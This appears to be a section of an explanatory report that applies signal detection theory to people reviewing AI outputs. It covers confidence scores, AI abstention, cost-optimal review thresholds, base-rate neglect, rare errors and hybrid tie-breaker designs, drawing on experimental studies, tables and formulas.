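An interface can also present evidence and leave the conclusion to the reviewer. In their experiment on spotting themes in sets of words, Benk and Miller compared this design with three that included a recommendation. The AI was right 70% of the time. The shifts below are relative to people who worked without AI. Their threshold was 1.16, which means they were strongly reluctant to say that a theme was present.

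| Interface | Shift in c |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools to explore alternatives | −0.21 |
| Evidence and tools, no recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

The shift was significant in all three designs with a recommendation, but accuracy and task d′ did not differ significantly. In two of these designs, recommendation only and recommendation with explanation, the threshold also fell between the ten practice trials and the ten test trials. It did not fall for people without a recommendation. They averaged 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who saw only a recommendation.

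The evidence that removing the recommendation protects the threshold is weaker than the table suggests. The shift of −0.09 has a 95% interval of about −0.21 to 0.03, which includes the −0.19 for a plain recommendation. A lower threshold is also not necessarily worse, because that depends on how harmful it is to miss a theme compared with wrongly reporting one. For example, with a task d′ of 1, someone whose c is 1.16 would recognize only about 25% of the themes that were present and wrongly report a theme 5% of the time. At a c of 0.82, the value with explanations, they would recognize 37% and wrongly report a theme 9% of the time.

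These thresholds also concern the theme and not the AI, so they don't show whether people accepted wrong recommendations as readily as correct ones.

Benk and Miller's participants were all laypeople, and experts may respond differently to the same interface. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested tutors and members of the public on tutoring decisions with several interfaces. When the AI was correct, tutors gave more wrong answers than the public if they saw only its label, its highlighting, or highlighting with reasoning. The groups did not differ significantly without AI suggestions or when the AI gave a text explanation. The tutors may have had a stricter threshold for accepting the AI's suggestions, but establishing that would also require knowing how they responded to wrong suggestions.

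### Confidence that tracks correctness

Most of these measures give the reviewer no new evidence about each output. A confidence score adds evidence, and it can directly improve discernment if the AI is usually more confident when it is right.

Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy: How AI Metacognitive Sensitivity improves AI-assisted Decision Making*, describe this with signal detection theory. On a log-odds scale, the AI's confidence scores form one bell curve for its correct answers and another for its wrong ones, with the peaks d standard deviations apart. A reviewer who accepts every answer above some level of confidence has an H equal to the share of the first curve above that level, and an F equal to the share of the second. The reviewer's d′ is therefore exactly d, without any examination of the case. If the reviewer also has independent evidence of their own, worth a d′ of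 d₀, the best combination of the two gives

d′ = √(d₀² + d²)

For example, a reviewer with a d′ of 1 who receives confidence scores with a d of 1 can reach 1.41.

The more common measure of how well confidence tracks correctness is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It equals Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. An AUC of 0.5 means that the scores carry no information about which answers are correct. An AI that is right 66% of the time and reports 66% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated but has an AUC of 0.5.

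The best place for the cut-off is where the AI's chance of being right equals the reviewer's own. In the experiment, 110 people watched animations of colored dots and judged which of four colors was most common. They then saw the AI's answer and confidence, could revise their own answer, and were shown the correct answer. Before seeing the AI's advice, they were right 55% of the time. For someone with that accuracy who sets the cut-off perfectly, Li and Steyvers' formulas give the predictions below.

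| AI accuracy | AUC | d | Predicted H | Predicted F | Predicted final accuracy | Observed final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 66% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 1.00 | 83% | 49% | 71% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 1.73 | 87% | 27% | 76% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 3.29 | 96% | 7% | 82% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 3.29 | 95% | 5% | 77% | 78% |

People came close to the predictions and did better as the scores became more informative. The AI in the last row was less accurate than the others, but people did better with it than with the three 66% systems whose scores were less informative. An organization could therefore do better with the less accurate of two systems if people will review its output.

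Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, found that people adjust to an AI's confidence scores by changing both their baseline trust and how strongly they respond to differences in confidence. Changing baseline trust resembles a change in threshold, while changing the response to confidence differences can improve discernment if the scores are informative. Participants could learn what the scores meant because they saw the correct answer after each of 100 trials. Many professionals rarely learn whether an output was correct, so they would need training cases with known answers.

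Uninformative signals of doubt can make people more reluctant to accept AI output without making them much better at judging it. On the logic questions, highlighting uncertain words raised c by 0.41 but d′ by only 0.10. The highlighting marked words to which GPT-4o had given a low probability. A word's probability can be low because the same fact could be phrased in several ways, and it can be high even when the model's confidence in the fact is low.

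Even good scores leave the AI's confident mistakes in place, and a reviewer who relies on the score alone will accept all of them.

### Letting the AI abstain

Some systems give no answer when they are likely to be wrong. If a system abstains in the right cases, fewer wrong outputs reach the reviewer. That leaves the question of how abstaining affects the reviewer's judgment.

Wolczynski and colleagues isolated this effect in their personal finance experiment with 455 participants. The AI abstained on two randomly chosen decisions out of eight for one group and always gave advice to the other. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions. Among the roughly 30% who rated their own financial expertise highest, 53.3% accepted that advice if the AI had earlier abstained, compared with 38.2% if it had always given advice. Among the rest, acceptance was 68.1% with abstention and 73.4% without,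 a difference that was not significant.

All the advice was correct, so these figures are hit rates and there is no F to compare them with. The abstentions were random and gave no clue about which advice was right, so the self-rated experts most likely became less strict. If only their threshold moved, someone who had accepted 20% of wrong advice would now accept about 32%. That would be harmful unless the system also withheld enough of its wrong answers to compensate.

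Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the change to the lower effort of weighing less advice. Self-rated experts reported less mental burden with abstention, 2.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.6 without it. But the researchers estimate that this lower burden accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points, and the rest is unexplained.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, studied abstention that depended on whether the AI was right. They asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have up to three causes at once: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The AI gave a separate prediction for each cause. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For half of the clinicians, the system hid all of its wrong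 predictions and a few correct ones, and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician. The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose what to hide, so the system identified its errors better than any real system could.

The results cover only the decisions for which the system had reason to abstain.

| Condition | Correct treatment decisions | Needless treatments | Missed treatments |
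|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Wrong prediction shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Prediction withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the wrong predictions returned needless treatments to their original level of 40%, but clinicians still missed as many necessary treatments as when they saw the wrong predictions. If they had adopted a stricter threshold for treating, needless treatments would have fallen below 40%. Taken at face value, the rates correspond to a task d′ of 0.75 without AI and 0.43 when the AI abstained, so the clinicians seem to have become worse at judging these conditions. However, the drop in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% was not statistically significant, and the cases without AI always came first.

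When the AI gave no prediction for the condition, clinicians may have assumed that the patient did not have it, even though they had to confirm beforehand that a missing prediction did not mean this. The predictions the AI did give may also have drawn their attention away from other causes. Longer medical training did not appear to protect against these errors, as the rate of missed treatments rose by 11 percentage points among physicians and by 10 among nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

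Experience with AI may matter more. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a clinical decision support tool in practice, but by only 2 among those who had. Jabbour and colleagues did not test this difference for significance, and the experienced users were also older and more often physicians. To test whether practice helps, a hospital could randomly assign some clinicians to train on cases where the AI abstains, then compare how often trained and untrained clinicians miss a necessary treatment.

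## Deciding how skeptical to be and who should review

Whether a stricter threshold is better depends on how often the AI is wrong and how serious each kind of mistake is. Signal detection theory gives a formula for the threshold that minimizes the expected harm from mistakes. The formula also shows when an organization would do about as well accepting every output, or rejecting every output, as it would reviewing them.

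### The threshold with the lowest cost

Suppose that the AI is right with probability p. Take all the outputs that make exactly the same impression, x, on the reviewer, and let f(x | correct) and f(x | wrong) be the heights of the two bell curves at that point. Accepting these outputs has an expected cost proportional to (1 − p) × f(x | wrong) × the cost of accepting a wrong output. Rejecting them has an expected cost proportional to p × f(x | correct) × the cost of rejecting a correct one. Accepting is therefore cheaper when

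f(x | correct) / f(x | wrong) > β

β = [(1 − p) / p] × (cost of accepting a wrong output / cost of rejecting a correct one)

If the curves are normal and equally wide, and x is measured from the neutral point between them, the logarithm of the left-hand side is d′ × x. The best cut-off is the point where this equals ln β, so

c* = ln β / d′

Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, give a more general formula with a separate value for each of the four outcomes. β should use the difference in value between the right and wrong decisions on the same output. Read literally, their formula instead subtracts the values of the same response to different stimuli, which is correct only if both kinds of mistake have the same value.

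For an AI that is right 95% of the time, (1 − p)/p is 1/19, so a neutral threshold is best if accepting a wrong output does 19 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. The reviewer should lean toward accepting if the ratio of harms is below 19 and toward rejecting if it is above 19. The table applies the formula to two reviewers whose discernment is close to that of Reviewers A and B from the first section, with harm measured in units of one needless rejection.

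| Cost ratio | d′ | c* | H | F | Cost per 1,000 outputs | Cost of accepting all | Cost of rejecting all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | −0.26 | 93% | 16% | 143 | 500 | 950 |
| 10 | 0.6 | −1.07 | 91% | 78% | 471 | 500 | 950 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.66 | 72% | 3% | 404 | 5,000 | 950 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 2.77 | 0.7% | 0.1% | 949 | 5,000 | 950 |

Because d′ is in the denominator, a reviewer with less discernment needs a more extreme threshold. The weaker reviewer should accept nearly everything at a ratio of 10 and reject nearly everything at a ratio of 100. Blanket skepticism can therefore be the right policy when errors are very harmful. At a ratio of 100, a neutral threshold would give this reviewer a loss of about 2,270, more than twice the loss from rejecting everything.

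However, the weaker reviewer improves little on a blanket policy. At a ratio of 100, the review reduces the loss by 1 unit out of 950 compared with rejecting everything unread. At a ratio of 10, it reduces the loss by 29 out of 500 compared with accepting everything, before counting the cost of the reviewer's time. Reviewer B's actual threshold of 0.55 produces a loss of 670 at a ratio of 10 and 1,570 at a ratio of 100, both worse than the better blanket policy.

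The cost ratio also depends on what happens after a rejection. Suppose redoing an output does 1 unit of harm, in extra work, and using a wrong output does 100. If the redone work is always right, the ratio is 99. But if people doing the work themselves make an equally harmful error 5% of the time, rejecting a correct output does 6 units of harm, 1 from the work and 5 from the risk of a new error. Rejecting a wrong output then prevents only 94 units, so the ratio falls to 94/6, or about 16, and the reviewer should be more willing to accept. Rejecting everything makes sense only if the replacement is enough more reliable than the AI to justify the extra work.

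### Why people miss the best threshold

People usually move their threshold in the right direction but not far enough. Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, asked 319 people which of two squares contained more dots. In some trials, a cue indicated that one side was three times as likely to be right. In others, a correct answer on one side earned three points instead of one. Both cues make β equal to 3, so the ideal shift is the same at a given level of skill.

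| Cue | Median size of c | Median best size of c |
|---|---|---|
| One side three times as likely | 0.55 to 0.75 | 0.76 to 0.95 |
| One side worth three times as much | 0.19 to 0.30 | 0.67 to 0.74 |

Participants shifted their threshold about three-quarters of the way to the best one in response to the probabilities, but only about a third of the way in response to the payoffs. Locke and Robinson's reanalysis of a tone-recognition task gives a similar result for payoffs. One answer earned four times as much as the other, so the best c was −0.40, but healthy participants averaged −0.13. The result for probabilities is less clear, because Zheng and colleagues' cue was right in only 66% of trials rather than the 75% it implied. Measured against the actual 66%, participants shifted their threshold slightly too far, but they received no feedback from which they could have learned this.

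Reviewers who respond too weakly to costs could accept far more wrong outputs. With a 95% accurate AI and a cost ratio of 100, the AI's accuracy contributes −2.94 to ln β and the costs contribute 4.61. A reviewer with a d′ of 2.5 who made three-quarters of the adjustment for accuracy and a third of the adjustment for costs would have a c of −0.27 instead of 0.66. They would accept 16% of wrong outputs instead of 3%, and the cost per 1,000 outputs would rise from 404 to about 880. This example extrapolates from a task with dots and a ratio of three, but it shows how a reviewer who knows that errors are serious can still be too lenient.

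Base-rate neglect, giving too little weight to how common something is, has the opposite effect. Von Felten and colleagues illustrate it with a mammogram that detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive have it, but people often estimate close to 80%. A reviewer who ignores the AI's accuracy makes the same mistake by treating (1 − p)/p as 1. At a cost ratio of 10, the reviewer with a d′ of 2.5 would then have a c of 0.92 and reject 37% of correct outputs, compared with 7% at the best threshold.

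Telling reviewers how accurate the AI is may not be enough to prevent this. *Base-rate sensitivity through implicit learning* cites studies in which people made limited use of base rates they had only read about, but responded to ones they had encountered directly. In Starke and Baber's *The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome quality*, 36 people looked for financial fraud with a decision aid. Only those told it was 100% reliable followed it systematically. People who know an aid makes mistakes have reason to follow it selectively, but selective use helps only if they can tell which advice is wrong.

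A single threshold may also be too simple a description. In two experiments on judging numerical readings, *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) found that people seemed to mix two strategies. On some trials they shifted their threshold toward the aid's diagnosis, but not far enough, and on others they deferred to it.

### When wrong outputs are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. For someone reviewing an accurate AI, the rare target is a wrong output, and missing it means accepting it. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed experiments in which students looked for blast cells among images of white blood cells. When the students knew that only 10% of the images showed blast cells, they missed an average of 51.1% of the blast cells.

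Leaning toward the more common answer reduces the total number of mistakes, so it is sensible when misses and false alarms are equally serious. It becomes a fault when a miss is much more serious than a false alarm, and this fault is likely because people adjust only weakly for how serious each kind of mistake is.

Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. If each of three independent people is right with probability r, their majority is right with probability r³ + 3r²(1 − r), which is lower than r whenever r is below 50%. Taking the majority judgment of seven students increased the share of blast cells missed in the 10% condition. Reviewers who see the same mix of cases tend to be biased in the same direction, so their errors don't cancel out.

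Epping and colleagues also tested two remedies with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users label medical images in contests. Blast cells made up 20% of the unlabeled images, and participants received feedback on a separate third of the images. One remedy was to raise the share of blast cells in the feedback images from 20% to 50%, which reduced misses but increased false alarms, as a shift in threshold would. An organization could similarly make its reviewers stricter by including more errors in the items they get feedback on.

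The other remedy was to correct the answers afterwards. Participants gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, and the researchers rescaled them with the formula

ln[new / (1 − new)] = a × ln[old / (1 − old)] + b

where they estimated a and b from images with known answers. With feedback at 20%, combining nine yes-or-no votes missed about 28% of the blast cells. Averaging nine rescaled probabilities and then rescaling the average reduced this to about 9%, with a false-alarm rate of only about 3%. Rescaling each person's answers without the final step made misses more common. The lesson for review is that an organization can collect graded ratings and set the cut-off itself, instead of asking people to change how strict they are.

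Radiologists' thresholds also appear to depend on the mix of cases. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) had three radiologists reread 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, without telling them this proportion. The last row covers a second session, at least six weeks later, with an AI set up for ordinary screening.

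| Reading | Diagnostic sensitivity | Diagnostic specificity | Task d′ | c for calling cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% | 2.4 | 0.93 |
| Reread without AI | 81% | 67% | 1.3 | −0.21 |
| Reread with AI | 75% | 86% | 1.8 | 0.20 |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues suggest that the radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was and changed their threshold without realizing it. Because task d′ fell, either something else also changed or the equal-width assumption fails. The original readers were different people, and they had each woman's biopsy history and reported symptoms. Still, a test with many errors may make a reviewer look stricter than they are at work, where errors are rare.

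### As the AI becomes more accurate

A more accurate AI shifts the best threshold toward accepting. In the next table, the cost ratio stays at 100 and only the AI's accuracy changes.

| AI accuracy | Cost ratio at which c* is 0 | c* for d′ 2.5 | Share of errors caught | c* for d′ 0.6 | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 1.29 | 99% | 5.36 | Nearly all |
| 95% | 19 | 0.66 | 97% | 2.77 | 99.9% |
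| 99% | 99 | 0.00 | 90% | 0.02 | 62% |
| 99.9% | 999 | −0.92 | 63% | −3.84 | Almost none |

Even an ideal reviewer should catch a smaller share of errors as the AI improves, so a falling catch rate does not by itself show complacency. The weaker reviewer should reject nearly everything when 95% of the AI's outputs are correct and accept nearly everything when 99.9% are. Their judgment helps most between those levels. At 99%, their decisions lead to a loss of about 760 per 1,000 outputs, compared with 990 for rejecting everything and 1,000 for accepting everything.

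Keeping reviewers attentive also becomes more expensive. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) shows that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the final output, the cost of sustaining any effort grows without limit as the AI improves. Suppose checking an output takes effort worth $1 to the reviewer and catches 80% of errors. If 5% of outputs are wrong, checking makes a correct result 4 percentage points more likely, so it is worth the reviewer's effort only if the bonus is at least $25 per correct output. If 0.1% are wrong, the bonus has to be at least $1,250.

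Paying reviewers for catching planted errors avoids this problem, because the organization decides how many to plant. It would also have to deduct pay for each correct output they reject, or reviewers could earn the most by rejecting everything.

*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) describes a mathematical model in which a better AI can make the combined result worse. Workers divide limited effort among projects according to how capable they think the AI is. If they overestimate it, they may reduce their effort by more than the AI's improvement makes up for. If they underestimate it, the results still improve, but more slowly. The model shows that this decline is possible but doesn't estimate how common it is.

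A person can add less to a better AI without trying any less hard. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) had 18 students look for forbidden items in X-rays of baggage with an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. When the aid gave a simple "Danger" or "Safe" message, the students' task d′ exceeded the aid's by about 70%, 41% and 11%. If a person's own evidence is worth a task d′ of 1.45, combining it perfectly with the aid's would give gains of 70%, 32% and 15%. The observed decline is close to the predicted one, although each group had only six people and Zhou had excluded one participant for being less accurate than the aid.

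Combining evidence badly can cancel the gain. When the 90% aid gave four graded messages instead of two, the students' task d′ was 1.87, below the aid's own 2.56.

### A second person to break ties

Advice works only if people can judge when to take it. Berger and colleagues propose an alternative called the hybrid confirmation tree, which doesn't require that judgment. A person and the AI judge each case independently, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, decides.

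The researchers used the ten datasets mentioned earlier, which contain over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, to compare this method with ordinary AI advice. Besides those already described, the tasks include classifying beer and book reviews as positive or negative and detecting fake hotel reviews. They simulated the tree by pairing people who had judged the same cases without advice.

Let h be a person's accuracy and p the AI's. If people never abandon an answer that the AI agrees with, their accuracy with advice is

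hp + h(1 − p)(1 − F) + (1 − h)pH

where H and F cover only disagreements. The terms are the cases where both are right, where the person correctly rejects the AI's answer, and where the person correctly adopts it. In the tree, the second person resolves the disagreements, so the accuracy is

hp + h(1 − p)h + (1 − h)ph

The table shows the percentage of all cases that end in a correct answer for a person who is right 75% of the time and an AI that is right 85% of the time. For people who received advice in these datasets, H was 34% and F was 20%, as reported earlier.

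| Method | Both right at first | Only the person right at first | Only the AI right at first | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person with advice | 63.8 | 9.0 | 7.2 | 80% |
| Tie-breaker, by the formula | 63.8 | 8.4 | 15.9 | 88% |
| AI alone | 63.8 | 0 | 21.3 | 85% |
| Tie-breaker, at the observed rates | 63.8 | 5.3 | 15.1 | 84% |

The formula assumes that errors are independent, so the tie-breaker is right 75% of the time whether the AI was right or wrong. In the datasets, tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71% of disagreements where it was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% of those where it was wrong. Cases that mislead the AI often mislead people too. At these rates, the tree in the example no longer beats the AI alone.

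The tree was still more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by an average of 4.45 percentage points (range 0.2 to 6.6). Berger and colleagues examined 16 conditions in which people had explanations or other extra information from the AI, and the tree did better in 11, about the same in 2 and worse in 3. All 3 involved fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51% of the time and were therefore poor tie-breakers.

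Berger and colleagues argue that advice is weak because people cannot tell correct advice from wrong advice well enough and don't take enough of it. The tree seems to correct mainly the second fault. If the tie-breaker's choice is counted as accepting or rejecting the AI's answer, H is 71% and F is 53%. Discernment is then almost the same as for people with advice (d′ of 0.48, compared with 0.43), but the threshold is much more lenient (c of −0.31, compared with 0.63).

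A lenient threshold suited these cases. The AI was right in 21 of every 34 disagreements, so if wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting its answer are equally bad, the best c for a d′ of 0.43 is −1.1. On these averages, always adopting the AI's answer would have been right in 62% of disagreements, the same as the tie-breakers and more than the 52% for people with advice.

A related study by the same group, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), supports this reading. In six datasets, the tree was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions, but it was always less accurate than the AI alone. In theory, it can be more accurate than both if people and the AI are similarly accurate and tend to make different mistakes. Every final decision also has a person's approval, which may matter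 more to a hospital or a court than a small loss of accuracy.

The organization can also adjust the tree's strictness by changing how readily the AI calls a tumor malignant. If the AI does so at the slightest suspicion, the tree clears a patient only when two people consider the tumor benign. If the AI calls almost everything benign, two people have to agree that a tumor is malignant. Adjusting the AI is more reliable than asking doctors to give more weight to missed cancers.

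One limit of the method is that it requires a second person when the first person and the AI disagree, which happened in 22% to 49% of cases, or as few as 20% by the figures for expert endoscopists. Nobody reexamines the errors that the first person and the AI share, which were about 10% of all cases in the ten datasets. The method also needs answers that people can reach independently and compare, so it suits a diagnosis better than a long summary, where writing an independent version would defeat the purpose of using AI.

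### Who should break the ties

In five datasets, the same people worked with and without advice. Berger and colleagues divided these participants into low, mid and high performers by their accuracy without advice. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the tree was than the first person with AI advice.

| First person | Any tie-breaker | Low-performing tie-breaker | Mid-performing tie-breaker | High-performing tie-breaker |
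|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low performer | +8.0 | −1.0 | +9.3 | +17.0 |
| Mid performer | +3.2 | −3.3 | +3.3 | +9.7 |
| High performer | +1.9 | −2.9 | +2.1 | +5.6 |

Berger and colleagues recommend using the best performers as tie-breakers, since they are scarce and only a minority of cases need them. For example, a junior doctor could read every scan, and a senior doctor could read only those where the junior doctor and the AI disagree. This uses experts' skill at judging cases without requiring them to be good at judging the AI. High and low performers did not differ systematically in their discernment or threshold when they received advice.

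The estimated gains from having a high performer break ties are probably too high, because the same answers were used both to rank people and to break the ties. Lucky answers therefore raised both a person's rank and the estimated gain.

Luck may also distort the comparison between performance groups. Dermatologists in one dataset judged only about 14 skin lesions each, and judged them again with advice. The tree's advantage over advice was 8.4 points for high performers and none for low performers, the reverse of the overall pattern. Regression to the mean could explain this, because low performers would tend to do better on the second reading even without advice, while the tree still used their first answers. In the rearrest dataset, where people revised the answer they had just given, the advantage was 11.5 points for low performers and 0.4 for high performers.

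### Choosing review, delegation or a second reader

An organization can delegate some cases to the AI and others to people instead of having a person review every output. Agarwal and colleagues recommend this for radiology. Suppose an AI is confident in half the cases and is right in 90% of those and 70% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 80%, the same as that of a person who is right 80% of the time in both groups. Leaving the confident cases to the AI and giving the others to the person raises accuracy to 85%. The gain disappears if the AI's difficult cases are also hard for the person, whose accuracy on them would then be closer to 70%.

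People who receive the difficult cases should usually not see the AI's answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence and was right only 38% of the time. The AI's help made people more accurate when the AI was right, but not meaningfully more accurate when it was wrong. People who saw a wrong answer from the AI adopted it more than half the time.

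To choose between these options, an organization can compare their expected costs. Let R be the cost ratio and k the cost of reviewing one output, both measured in needless rejections. The expected costs per output are

accept everything: (1 − p)R

reject everything: p

review: p(1 − H) + (1 − p)FR + k

The choice can then proceed as follows:

1. Estimate p and R, and measure H and F on all outputs under working conditions. Calculate the three costs, using both the reviewers' actual threshold and the best one for their d′.
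2. If accepting everything is cheapest, use the AI without routine review where the law allows it, and have experts check a random sample. If rejecting everything is cheapest, do the work without the AI.
3. If review is cheapest only at the best threshold, have reviewers rate each output on a scale and set the cut-off for them.
4. Repeat the calculation for each type of case and each level of AI confidence. If the answers differ, delegate the reliable group to the AI and have people do the unreliable group without seeing its output.
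5. If people can answer the cases independently, try a tie-breaker on a sample with known answers. Adopt it if it beats both ordinary review and always following the AI by enough to pay for the second person, or if a person must approve every decision and it beats ordinary review.
6. Recalculate after every update to the AI, because a change in accuracy from 95% to 99.9% can reverse the best policy for the same reviewer.
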